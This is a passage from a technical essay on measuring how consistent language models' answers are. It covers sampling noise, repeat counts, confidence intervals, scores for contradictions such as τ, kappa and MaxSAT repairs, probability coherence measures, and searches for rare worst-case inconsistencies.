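The noise term σ in this study includes both sampling noise and any effect of changing the wording, because Potash asked each wording only once. The three wordings are very similar, so a residual that persists across them might shrink under a more thorough rewording.

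Larger residuals went with larger errors in the direct answer in all seven models, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. When the residual was above 0.5, the average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when it was at most 0.1. Part of this link is automatic, since two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The residual doesn't show which estimate is wrong. The direct answer was wrong more often for Gemini, and the calculated one for Haiku and DeepSeek.

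Most of the persistent incoherence varied from item to item, so adding a fixed correction to every answer wouldn't remove it. Potash also compared different wordings of the same item, and the wordings that led to more reasoning produced answers that were neither more nor less coherent.

### Repeats in the same conversation

All these calculations assume that one reply can't influence another. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when it can. They had small open models answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with each earlier answer still in the context.

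A coherent forecaster shouldn't expect its probabilities to move in a particular direction. If it expects to raise its probability for option B from 40% to 60%, it should already be at 60%. Llama-3.1-8B broke this rule, as its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers before settling. Kim and colleagues suggest that the earlier answers give the model a summary of its own uncertainty, which steadies the later ones.

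The researchers describe the settled probabilities as the model's true belief, but the accuracy results count against this. On a test of common sense, Llama was right 78% of the time when it answered directly and 50% when they used its long sequences of answers. Accuracy returned to 78% when they first put five independently drawn answers in the prompt, which also reduced the drift. The settled probabilities therefore depend on how the sequence begins, and an answer can become stable without becoming more accurate. Repeats for a consistency test should come from separate conversations.

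### Whether to remove the noise

Whether to remove sampling noise depends on the purpose of the measurement. Each visitor to the museum sees only one reply. If the chatbot says yes 90% of the time under both wordings, 18% of pairs of visitors will get conflicting answers, even though the average answers agree. That instability is a defect for the museum, and the uncorrected conflict rate measures it.

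The excess instead shows whether the model treats two equivalent questions differently. Developers need to know this because the remedies differ. Software can reduce noise by asking several times and combining the answers, but if the problem is wording or persistent incoherence, repeating the question will only give a more precise estimate of the same conflicting answers.

Repeating a single prompt can also make a model look more dependable than it is. Faghih and colleagues compared five attempts at one wording with one attempt at each of five wordings. Varying the wording lowered the chance that all five attempts would be correct by 0.5 to 11.3 percentage points and raised the chance that at least one would be correct by 1.1 to 9.7 points. A tester should therefore report the raw conflict rate, the disagreement between repeats of the same prompt, and how far the first exceeds the second.

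A majority vote is a poor substitute for these figures because it hides how divided the answers were. With "yes" rates of 0.9 and 0.6, a vote over many replies gives yes for both phrasings, so the score shows no conflict even though 42% of visitor pairs would get conflicting answers. With rates of 0.51 and 0.49, a vote over enough replies gives opposite answers, although the wording has almost no effect. If the vote combines all the wordings into one answer, the score cannot show any inconsistency, as *One Bias Score, Two Factors* points out.

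### Why temperature zero does not solve the problem

When the answer is a single token, setting the temperature to zero has a similar effect to taking a majority vote, because the software always chooses the more probable answer. If the probability of "yes" is 0.9 for one phrasing of a question and 0.6 for another, the model answers "yes" to both every time, which hides the difference. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, the two answers always conflict, even though the probabilities are almost the same.

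Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. In the paper's example, a model's chances of being right on a set of true/false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their variance is 1/12. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0, which raises the variance to 1/4. Lowering the temperature has turned random variation within each question into variation between questions, which asking each question repeatedly can't reduce.

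Setting the temperature to zero also doesn't remove the rounding differences. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these hardly affect token probabilities near 0 or 1 but matter between 0.2 and 0.8, where a small change is most likely to alter an answer. Potash notes that most reasoning models don't let users control the temperature. A tester should normally use the setting the product uses.

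### How many repeats

Two replies per wording are the minimum for measuring noise, but they give an imprecise result. Suppose a tester asks 100 questions in two wordings, with K replies to each, and the wording has no effect. If the "yes" rate is p for every question, the pair-counting method gives an estimated excess for each question with variance

4p²(1 − p)² × [1/(K(K − 1)) + 1/K²].

The table gives the 95% margin of error for the average over the 100 questions.

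| Replies per wording | Total calls | Margin if p = 0.9 | Margin if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | ±3.1 points | ±8.5 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | ±1.1 points | ±2.9 points |
| 10 | 2,000 | ±0.5 points | ±1.4 points |

Extra replies per wording are especially useful here. With a budget of 2,000 calls, asking 100 questions with ten replies per wording would give a margin of ±0.5 points at p = 0.9, compared with ±1.4 for 500 questions with two replies per wording. But if the effect of wording varies a lot between questions, the tester also needs more questions to get a representative average.

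Ordinary accuracy scores benefit less from repeats. In Miller's example, where the chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, asking four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

The more replies a tester samples, the more likely it is that at least one will differ from the others, so one differing reply shouldn't be enough to count a question as inconsistent. If a model says yes 90% of the time, two replies will disagree 18% of the time, but ten replies will include at least one disagreement 65% of the time. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih and colleagues found conflicting answers in up to 47% of sets of paraphrases at temperature zero. That figure depends partly on how many paraphrases each set contained.

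Results also vary when the whole test is repeated. When Rane compared pairs of restarts, between 25 and 62 questions changed correctness. With only one pair as the baseline, an unchanged system failed a test meant to detect harmful changes. Rane therefore recommends at least three runs.

### Intervals and comparisons between models

Replies to the same question tend to be alike, so ten replies to each of 100 questions are not 1,000 independent observations. The simplest way to allow for this is a clustered bootstrap. The tester draws 100 questions at random from the 100, allowing repeats, keeps all the replies to each question together, and recalculates the score. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the scores gives a 95% confidence interval. If several questions concern the same animal or come from the same template, the tester should keep those together too. On three benchmarks,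 Miller found that standard errors were 1.1 to 3 times as large after allowing for groups of related questions.

Even a clustered interval accounts only for uncertainty from choices that varied during the test. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) shows in simulations that adding questions doesn't reduce the error that comes from using a single prompt or judge. The interval shrinks but the error stays, so the interval becomes more likely to miss the true value.

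To compare two models, the tester should give both the same questions and analyze the difference on each one. This removes much of the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates this with HumanEval, a programming test of 164 questions. When a model scores about 50%, separate averages must differ by about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. Comparing question by question and averaging over repeats reduces this to 2 to 4 points.

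Potash used a paired test of this kind. The test takes the difference between two models' residuals on each item, randomly flips the signs many times, and counts how often the resulting average difference is as large as the observed one. With a correction for 21 comparisons, GPT was clearly more coherent than Gemini, GLM, Grok and Haiku, but the test couldn't distinguish it from Opus or DeepSeek.

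Groups of related questions can also make such comparisons less certain. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared neighboring models in the top ten of a benchmark. Treating all questions as independent left four of the nine pairs without a clear winner. Grouping the questions by subject raised that number to five or six in almost every resample.

The museum can measure sampling noise by repeating only part of its test. It could ask all 400 paraphrase pairs once to estimate how often visitors would get conflicting answers, then choose 100 pairs at random and ask each wording four more times. Each step takes 800 calls, and the second brings the 100 chosen pairs to five replies per wording.

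## Scoring a whole set of beliefs

After collecting and cleaning the answers, a tester has to turn them into a score. The same answers can produce very different scores, depending on whether the tester counts broken rules, failed topics, or the answers that would have to change to make the set consistent.

### Counting agreement and violations

If every question in a set should get the same answer, as with paraphrases, the simplest score is pairwise agreement, the share of pairs of answers that match. If a model says yes to k of n wordings,

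agreement = [k(k − 1) + (n − k)(n − k − 1)] / [n(n − 1)].

A model that says yes to four of five wordings scores 60%, because 6 of the 10 pairs of answers match. With all-or-nothing scoring, a set passes only if all the answers match, so this one fails.

Implications need a different count, because a model never breaks one whose premise it denies. In their 2019 work on NLI models, Li and colleagues defined two scores that deal with this. They put answers that the same rules connect into a group, such as a pair of sentences judged in both orders. Then

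ρ = (groups with a broken rule) / (all groups)

τ = (groups with a broken rule) / (groups where the premise of at least one rule holds).

Li and colleagues call ρ the global violation and τ the conditional violation. The all-or-nothing score is 1 − ρ. A model can lower ρ by rarely accepting a premise. The conditional violation corrects for this but doesn't show how often the rules apply, so Li and colleagues want both ρ and τ to be low.

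Their results show how much ρ and τ can differ. They tested whether the language model BERT still labeled a pair of sentences as a contradiction with the order swapped. Increasing the training data from 5% to 100% of one dataset cut ρ from 26.3% to 18.6%, but τ only from 64.4% to 60.3%. Dividing ρ by τ gives the share of groups where a premise held, which fell from 41% to 31%. Most of the improvement in ρ therefore came from the model labeling fewer pairs as contradictions.

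Kassner and colleagues adapted τ for BeliefBank by counting rules instead of groups:

τ = (broken rules) / (rules whose premise the model accepts).

They report 1 − τ as the consistency score. The two versions of τ can differ considerably. Suppose a model judges 100 sentence pairs in both orders, and answers "contradiction" in only one order for 60 pairs and in both orders for the other 40. Counting groups gives a τ of 60%. Counting each direction as a rule gives 60 broken rules out of 60 + 2 × 40 = 140, or 43%.

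The next table applies the rule-counting version to the four statements and four rules about the swallow.

| Model's answers | Rules that apply | Rules broken | τ | Passes as a group? | Fewest changes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to all four | 4 | 2 | 50% | No | 1 |
| Yes to "bird" and "fish" only | 4 | 4 | 100% | No | 2 |
| Yes to "bird" only | 2 | 1 | 50% | No | 1 |
| No to "fish", yes to the rest | 2 | 0 | 0% | Yes | 0 |
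| No to all four | 0 | 0 | Undefined | Yes | 0 |

In the first row, τ is 2/4 because the list includes the conflict between "bird" and "fish" in both directions. If the list included it only once, τ would be 1/3 for the same answers. In the last row, the model denies everything, so ρ is 0 and τ is 0/0.

### Correcting for chance

The earlier correction for coin tossing, (s − s₀) / (1 − s₀), also works for whole groups. Of the 16 possible sets of answers about the swallow, 8 satisfy every rule, so s₀ is 50%. A model that passes 90% of such groups has a corrected score of 0.8.

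However, a model that leans towards yes will give matching answers more often than a fair coin would. If it answers yes 90% of the time regardless of the question, two of its answers will match 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 to compare human raters, uses this figure as s₀. If the model's answers to paraphrases match 91% of the time, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, while the coin-tossing correction gives 0.82.

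A similar correction works for implications. Let b be the share of all conclusions that the model accepts, including conclusions about things that don't fit the premise. If the model's answers to the conclusions were unrelated to its answers to the premises, τ would be about 1 − b, so the corrected score is 1 − τ / (1 − b). For example, a model scores zero if it accepts 95% of conclusions and breaks 5% of the rules that apply.

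Kappa can understate consistency when nearly every question has the same true answer. If a model says yes to 98% of questions in each wording and its answers to the two wordings match 97% of the time, kappa is only 0.23. Using equal numbers of questions with true answers of yes and no avoids most of this problem. The tester should also report the uncorrected agreement.

### The smallest repair

Another way to score a belief graph is to count the fewest answers that would have to change for every constraint to hold. The model that says yes to all four statements about the swallow scores one, because changing its answer to either "bird" or "fish" would satisfy every constraint.

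If the constraints are true, at least this many answers are wrong. The true answers satisfy every constraint, so correcting all the wrong answers would repair the graph, and the smallest repair can't need more changes than that. The actual number of wrong answers can be higher. For the swallow, the minimum is one, but the answer about gills is wrong as well.

The smallest repair, meaning the fewest beliefs a model would have to change to satisfy every rule, distinguishes one mistake with many consequences from many separate mistakes. Suppose a model says a swallow is a fish but denies ten things that the rules say are true of every fish. It breaks ten rules out of ten, but withdrawing the belief that a swallow is a fish fixes them all. A second model that breaks one rule about each of ten animals also breaks ten out of ten, but it needs ten changes.

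### Weighted MaxSAT

Counting changes doesn't show whether to withdraw "bird" or "fish". Weighted MaxSAT, short for maximum satisfiability, chooses between repairs by giving a weight to each answer and each rule. A program called a solver then looks for the set of answers with the lowest total cost:

cost = (weights of the changed answers) + (weights of the broken rules).

If every answer has a weight of 1 and no rule may be broken, the lowest total penalty is the smallest number of answers that must change to satisfy every rule. In BeliefBank, an answer's weight depends on the model's confidence in it.

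Suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 for "bird", 0.6 for "fish", 0.7 for "has gills" and 0.9 for "has wings", and each rule has a weight of 1. The first column of figures below gives the penalty for each repair under the original four rules. The second adds the rule "if X has gills, X is a fish", and the third also adds "if X has wings, X is a bird".

| Answers withdrawn | Four rules | Plus the gills rule | Plus both rules |
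|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| "Bird" | 0.9 | **0.9** | 1.9 |
| "Fish" | **0.6** | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| "Fish" and "has gills" | 1.3 | 1.3 | **1.3** |

With the original rules, the solver withdraws "fish" but keeps the false answer that a swallow has gills. With the gills rule added, that false answer counts as evidence for "fish", so the solver withdraws "bird" and labels the swallow a fish with wings. With the wings rule added as well, every answer is correct, even though the wings rule is false for bats and butterflies and the gills rule is nearly true (tadpoles are an exception). The result depends on how many rules support each side as well as on whether the rules are true.

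The solver's choice also depends on the weights. If each of the original rules had a weight of only 0.2, the penalty for keeping all four answers would be 0.4, and the solver would leave the contradiction in place.

A person can check 16 combinations by hand, but each extra statement doubles that number. Solvers avoid checking most combinations one by one, though some problems still take too long to solve exactly.

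### Repairing real belief graphs

Kassner and colleagues used a MaxSAT solver to correct the answers of Macaw, a question-answering model from 2021. They asked it questions about 85 animals and plants in ten batches, and after each batch they ran the solver on all the answers collected so far. They scored the answers with F1 rather than accuracy because most of the statements were false, so a model could have achieved high accuracy by denying nearly everything.

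| | Consistency before solving | Consistency after solving | F1 before solving | F1 after solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one batch | 73.2% | 98.2% | 69.2 | 72.3 |
| After ten batches | 72.5% | 96.0% | 69.3 | 85.8 |

The solver raised consistency by about 25 percentage points after both the first and last batches, but F1 rose by 3 points after the first and 16 after the last. After one batch, few rules connected the answers, so the solver had little evidence about which of two conflicting answers to withdraw. It had more evidence after later batches. For example, Macaw classified a pine as both a plant and a vertebrate. It also classified a pine as a tree, so withdrawing "plant" would have broken more rules, and the solver withdrew "vertebrate".

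Macaw's errors were also easy for this method to correct. The model accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. The method therefore mostly had to withdraw false answers, such as "A poodle is a bathroom", which mutual exclusion rules are good at.

These results probably overstate how well the method would work elsewhere. The solver minimized violations of the same rules used to compute the consistency score, and most of the accuracy labels also came from those rules. The solver also introduced errors, such as classifying the rat as a cat.

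In a separate experiment, Kassner and colleagues left out the solver and put three of Macaw's earlier answers before each new question. Randomly chosen answers about the same animal or plant raised F1 to 77.8 but left consistency at 72.3%. Answers chosen because they might conflict with the new one raised F1 to 79.5 and consistency to 81.0%.

BeliefBank needed people to supply the rules. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) introduces ConCoRD, a system that uses an NLI model to estimate them by comparing the answers. In one example, a model's most likely answer to both "What is the capital of Afghanistan?" and "What is the capital of Georgia?" is Tbilisi. The NLI model detects the conflict, and the solver changes the first answer to Kabul, the model's second choice.

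ConCoRD raised the same-size Macaw model's F1 on BeliefBank's questions from 83.1 to 91.4 and its consistency from 83.5% to 92.0%. Using BeliefBank's own rules instead of the estimated ones gave slightly higher consistency (93.4%) but a lower F1 (86.2). The two studies' scores aren't comparable, because the wording of the questions and the number of rules changed. Macaw's starting consistency was 11 points higher than in the earlier study, even though the model and most of the facts were the same.

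Mitchell and colleagues also found that a solver can be too quick to reject a belief with many consequences. Suppose a belief implies ten statements, and the model accepts eight and denies two. Keeping the belief breaks two rules and rejecting it breaks none, so the eight accepted consequences do not count in the belief's favor.

ConCoRD scores each combination of answers by multiplying a factor for each rule and factors for the model's confidence. If the NLI model assigns an implication a probability of 90%, the factor is normally 0.1 when the implication is broken and 1 when it is satisfied. In the example, keeping the belief gives 0.1² = 0.01 and rejecting it gives 1. Mitchell and colleagues changed the factor from 1 to √0.1 when the implication is satisfied but its premise and conclusion are not both true. Rejecting the belief then gives (√0.1)¹⁰ = 0.00001, so keeping it scores 1,000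 times as high. The change improved ConCoRD's results on all the datasets they used.

A third system, REFLEX, gets both the statements and the rules from the model under test. *Language Models with Rationality* describes how the system prompts the model for reasons each possible answer might be true, checks whether the model believes those reasons, and then prompts for reasons behind them. In one case, the model generated the explanation that spiders give live birth because a spider is a rodent. The resulting graph of statements and rules averaged more than 350 nodes per question.

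| Question set | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

REFLEX made the models' answers more consistent but hardly more accurate, probably because its rules came from the model itself. BeliefBank's rules came from people and ConCoRD's from a second model, so both had an outside source of knowledge. The tasks also differed. In a review of 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong, about 30% involved a missing rule. For example, the system concluded that a person can't survive the loss of a lung because it had no rule that people have two. About 30% involved false beliefs that the solver had failed to correct.

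### Scores for probabilities

Probabilities rarely satisfy a rule exactly, so a tester needs to measure how far they miss. One score is the distance to the nearest coherent set:

d = the minimum, over all coherent sets q, of √[(1/n) Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)²],

where p₁, …, pₙ are the model's probabilities. If a model gives 0.7 to a statement and 0.6 to its negation, the nearest coherent pair is 0.55 and 0.45, and d is 0.15.

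Checking probabilities two at a time can miss a conflict. If a model gives 0.4 to each of three mutually exclusive outcomes, each pair adds up to an acceptable 0.8, but all three add up to 1.2. The distance for the whole set is 0.067, because each probability has to fall from 0.4 to 1/3.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) applied a distance of this kind to 12 open models, using probes to estimate probabilities for two statements and for a conditional sentence joining them. In every subject area, at most 0.21% of any model's pairs were exactly coherent. But the adjustment needed to make a pair coherent was typically small, with median distances of 0.015 for the locations of cities, 0.052 for the uses of medicines and 0.062 for the meanings of words. The test covers only pairs, so it doesn't measure how far each model's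 full set of probabilities is from coherence.

The arbitrage score in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* measures how much a trader could be sure of earning from a model's probabilities. It treats them as prices in a market where the trader can move a price from p to r. The trader then receives ln(r/p) if the event happens and ln[(1 − r)/(1 − p)] if it doesn't, which may be a loss. The score is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee whatever happens. For a statement with probability p and its negation with probability q, it is

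−2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)].

With probabilities of 0.7 for the statement and 0.6 for its negation, the trader does best by moving the prices to 0.555 and 0.445. If the statement is true, the profit is ln(0.555/0.7) + ln(0.555/0.4) = 0.095. If it is false, the profit is ln(0.445/0.3) + ln(0.445/0.6), which is also 0.095.

| Statement and negation | Excess or shortfall from 1 | Distance | Arbitrage score |
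|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.057 |
| 0.70 and 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.095 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 3.229 |

The first two pairs miss by the same amount, but the arbitrage score of the second is more than five times as high. The higher score makes sense if the probabilities will guide decisions about rare events, where the difference between 1% and 11% can matter more than the difference between 50% and 60%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* counts a score of 0.01 or more as a violation, which is roughly the score in the first row.

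The arbitrage score also uses the same unit for different relation types, so a tester can add up the scores from negation and conjunction checks. But a few extreme answers can dominate the total. The last pair in the table contributes about 318 times as much as the first, and if a model gave a probability of 1 to both a statement and its negation, the score would be infinite. A tester should therefore also report the share of checks above the threshold.

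The same paper offers a second score, based on a hypothetical forecaster that runs many simulations and reports how often each event occurs. That forecaster's probabilities would vary by chance, and the score measures how many standard deviations the model's probabilities are from what the forecaster would give.

Repairing probabilities has a weakness similar to REFLEX's. The researchers built a forecaster that adjusted its probabilities until a trader could no longer profit from inconsistencies between its answers to certain related questions. It became more consistent on the types of check it was adjusted for, but not on other types, and its forecasts did not become more accurate.

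### Scores for a single belief

Two measures from 2026 use the rest of a belief graph to judge how secure one answer is. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, proposed Neighbor-Consistency Belief (NCB). The tester asks the main question and m related ones many times each, and calculates

NCB = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m),

where p is the share of correct answers to the main question and p₁, …, pₘ are the shares for the related questions. The second part is a geometric mean.

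Xu and colleagues collected 2,000 facts that don't change over time, with an average of 7.84 related facts each. DeepSeek-V3.2 proposed the related facts, and experts helped check them. The researchers then tried to mislead a model on only the main questions it had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. In some prompts, other AI agents gave a wrong answer. Other prompts included a document, such as a news report or an academic paper, that supported the wrong answer or discussed the wrong person.

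The table gives the relative fall in the model's accuracy when other agents misled it, for the 35% of facts with the highest NCB and the 35% with the lowest.

| Model | High NCB | Low NCB |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.6% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 11.3% | 22.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.7% | 28.3% |

A model's answers to these main questions were therefore easier to change when it was less accurate on the surrounding facts, even though it had always answered the main questions correctly. The gap was not clearly smaller in larger Qwen2.5 models.

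Despite its name, NCB mostly measures accuracy. It requires an answer key, and a model with a perfectly consistent set of false beliefs would score zero. It is also sensitive to chance, because a zero on any one related question makes the whole score zero. Xu and colleagues asked each related question ten times, and a model with a 20% chance of answering a question correctly would fail all ten times in about 11% of cases. With eight related questions and perfect results on the other seven, getting that question right just once in ten tries would raise the score from zero to 0.75.

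Graded belief stability, the measure that Dies and colleagues propose, needs no answer key for the beliefs it scores, although their probes learn from labeled examples. It turns Leitgeb's account of stable belief into a matter of degree. Let X be the statements that the model does not reject, leaving out P itself, and t the threshold for belief. The stability of P is

γ(P) = (number of statements x in X for which Pr(P given x) > t) / (number of statements in X).

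For example, a model may give the same high probability to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as possible. Its belief about Oslo is then less stable, because that statement would count against it.

Dies and colleagues trained a probe to classify statements as true, false or neither. They used statements about invented places, medicines and words as examples of "neither". They estimated Pr(P given x) by applying another probe to sentences of the form "Given x, P". The threshold t was the lowest probability of "true" among the statements the first probe classified as true. With three classes, t could be as low as one third.

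For a typical model, average stability was 0.88 for beliefs about city locations, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for word meanings. A belief's probability explained less than half of the variation in its stability. To see whether stability mattered for behavior, Dies and colleagues paired beliefs with similar probabilities but different stability. They asked the model whether each belief was true, then challenged its answer three times with remarks such as "Are you sure about that?"

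The model's probability for its first answer changed more for the less stable belief in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The difference was usually small, with medians of 1 to 3 percentage points. Its 95% interval was entirely above zero in 11 combinations and entirely below zero in one. The probability could rise or fall, so a larger change doesn't necessarily mean that the model abandoned its first answer.

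γ depends heavily on how the researchers estimate the probabilities. When they used sentences of the form "x and P" instead, most scores moved close to 1 and the differences between subjects shrank. Swapping the order to "P and x" changed the results again. The two main methods still ranked beliefs similarly, with median correlations of 0.71 to 0.81. A second type of probe mostly reproduced the findings, but a third gave weaker and less regular results. It is therefore safer to use γ to rank one model's beliefs with one probe than to treat a score of 0.88 as a fact about the model.

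Another reason for caution is that some of the lower scores may come from how the probe responds to an odd sentence that joins two unrelated facts. Most of the statements in X are about other cities, medicines or words. For an ideal reasoner, learning that Surat is in India would not change the probability that Oslo is in Norway, so nearly all beliefs about separate facts should have a stability close to 1.

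### Size, density and the choice of score

Adding statements makes a graph larger, and adding rules about the same statements makes it denser. Either change can affect the score even if the model answers as before.

The all-or-nothing score is the most sensitive to the number of rules in a group. If a model has an independent 2% chance of breaking each rule, it fails 2% of groups with one rule, 33% of groups with 20 rules and 80% of groups with 80. The effect on τ depends on how hard the added rules are. Adding six rules about birds that the model satisfies lowers the swallow's τ from 2/4 to 2/10, but the contradiction remains and still takes one change to repair.

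For a fixed set of statements, adding rules can never reduce the smallest repair or the distance to coherence, because rules only narrow the range of acceptable answers. A similar effect may partly explain why Andrews and Sarkar found more incoherence among events with richer logical relationships. More relationships give a trader more ways to combine bets, so the trader's guaranteed profit could be larger even if the model's probabilities are equally good.

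| Claim to support | Score | What to keep fixed or report |
|---|---|---|
| People who word a question differently get the same answer | Pairwise agreement | The share of yes answers |
| The model accepts the consequences of its own answers | τ for each relation type | The number of rules that applied |
| The model can cover a whole topic without contradicting itself | 1 − ρ | The number of rules in each group |
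| At least this many answers are wrong | Smallest repair | The number of statements, and how well people checked the rules |
| The probabilities are close to coherent | Distance to the nearest coherent set | The set of events and relations |
| Someone could profit from the model's probabilities | Arbitrage score | The number of checks and the share above the threshold |
| A correct answer is likely to survive misleading context | NCB | The related questions and the number of repeats |
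| One belief is more secure than another | Graded stability | The model, the probe and the set of statements |

For the museum, τ for each relation type would show which kinds of question lead to inconsistent answers, and the smallest repair for each animal would show how many answers need to change. If the chatbot breaks 30 rules about swallows but changing one answer would resolve every violation, the staff can start with that answer. If the repair takes 15 changes, they should probably keep the chatbot from answering questions about swallows.

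## Searching for the worst inconsistencies

The scores above describe how a model did on a particular set of questions. The museum may also want to know whether any question could make its chatbot contradict itself badly, for example by telling one visitor that a snake is harmless and another that its bite can kill. A random sample of questions can estimate how often the chatbot contradicts itself, but a dangerous contradiction may be so rare that a tester has to search for it.

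### Why a search result is not a rate

Suppose a model gives conflicting answers to 1 in 1,000 sets of related questions, such as pairs of paraphrases. A random sample of 300 sets will contain no conflict 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰). If the model passes all 300, its conflict rate could still be about 1%, which would mean 1,000 conflicts for a chatbot that receives 100,000 such sets a year. A tester needs about 3,000 sets to have a 95% chance of seeing a conflict that occurs at a rate of 1 in 1,000.

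A successful search doesn't show that conflicts are common. Suppose every question has 200 equally common wordings, and the chatbot gives a conflicting answer to only one of them. A search that tries all 200 will find a conflict on 100% of the questions, but a visitor will use the wording that causes it only 0.5% of the time.

Very different models can also have the same average rate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied requests that models should refuse, but their statistics apply to any rare failure. They estimate the probability of failure for each question, then summarize these probabilities in several ways. The table applies these summaries to two imaginary models and 1,000 questions.

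| | Every question fails 0.1% of the time | One question always fails, the rest never do |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Failure rate on the worst question | 0.1% | 100% |
| Questions that fail more than half the time | 0% | 0.1% |
| Chance of at least one failure if each question comes up once | 63% | 100% |

Jones and colleagues also forecast the highest failure probability in a larger set of questions. They found that the logarithm of this probability shrinks toward zero by roughly the same factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. For example, if the highest probability is 0.1% among 100 questions and 1% among 1,000, its natural logarithm has shrunk by a third, from −6.9 to −4.6. Shrinking −4.6 by a third gives −3.1, or a probability of about 4.6%, among 10,000 questions. Forecasts made from at most 1,000 questions for sets of up to 90,000 were within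 a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The forecasts depend on the ten highest probabilities in the test set, so a few unusual questions can make them inaccurate.

### Random and genetic search in chess

The simplest search is random sampling, in which the tester draws inputs at random, tests each one and keeps the worst. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues did this with Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than people do. They generated 200,000 positions without pawns or castling, so that nothing in the rules depended on which way the board faced. Rotating or reflecting such a position shouldn't change who is winning. Leela rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and they recorded the largest difference in rating across seven rotations and reflections.

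The difference was above 0.05 for 20.2% of positions, above 0.5 for 0.09% (about 180 positions) and above 0.75 for 0.02% (about 40). Another check compared Leela's rating before and after its own recommended move. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, but once Black had played it, Leela put the chance at 0%. Letting Leela search eight times as far before answering reduced failures on this check by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

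Fluri and colleagues then tried a genetic search, which breeds new positions from the ones that fail worst:

1. Generate 1,000 random positions.
2. Score each by how much Leela's rating changes when the board turns by 180°.
3. Select high scorers through contests between randomly chosen positions.
4. Pair them up and swap some pieces between the two boards.
5. Make a small random change to each board, such as moving one piece.
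6. Repeat for up to 20 generations, then start again with new positions, until the search has tested 50,000 in total.

| Difference in rating | Random search | Genetic search, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.9%, 8.8%, 8.5% |
| Above 0.25 | 0.4% | 1.0%, 1.2%, 0.9% |
| Above 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2%, 0.5%, 0.3% |
| Above 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.09%, 0.2%, 0.08% |

The paper's main result, "up to 9×" more failures, comes from the last row, where the first run of the genetic search found about 45 positions and the random search about 5. The second run found about 100, so the multiple is not very precise. The random search found more positions with small differences, perhaps partly because the genetic search scored only one rotation. The genetic search's percentages are for positions it bred to fail, so they are weak evidence about chess positions in general.

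### Forecasts and legal judgments

The forecasting test by Fluri and colleagues used a fixed set of questions, so its results are rates for that set. Both models tested are now obsolete. The table shows how often each violation score was above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Four wordings of one question | 30.8% | 12.5% |
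| Quantities that can only rise, or only fall, over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Bayes' rule requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A), since both are the probability that A and B both happen. GPT-4's score on this check isn't comparable with its scores on the others, though it looks far worse. The Bayes score is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of only 0.04 reaches the 0.2 threshold for a strong violation. For example, products of 0.45 and 0.40 give a score of √0.05 ≈ 0.22. When the check is whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1, the sum has to be off by 0.2 to reach the same threshold.

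Sampling noise explained little of the inconsistency between wordings. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo the identical question four times instead of rewording it, only 6% of the sets had a difference above 0.2. Telling GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering cut its strong negation violations from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3% for rewordings and from 58.8% to 68.6% for Bayes' rule. Those rises could be due to chance, since the checks used only 104 and 51 sets of questions. The later benchmark *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* also uses fixed checks, but suggests that an agent could instead choose checks it expects a forecaster to fail.

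In their legal tests, targeted rewording exposed more inconsistencies than random rewording. A small language model predicted whether each of 500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights involved a violation of rights. Rewording a randomly chosen fact reversed the prediction only when the predicted probability of a violation was already close to 50%. Rewording the fact that the model weighted most heavily reversed half of the predictions of "no violation" and 7% of the predictions of "violation". Identifying that fact requires access to the model's internals.

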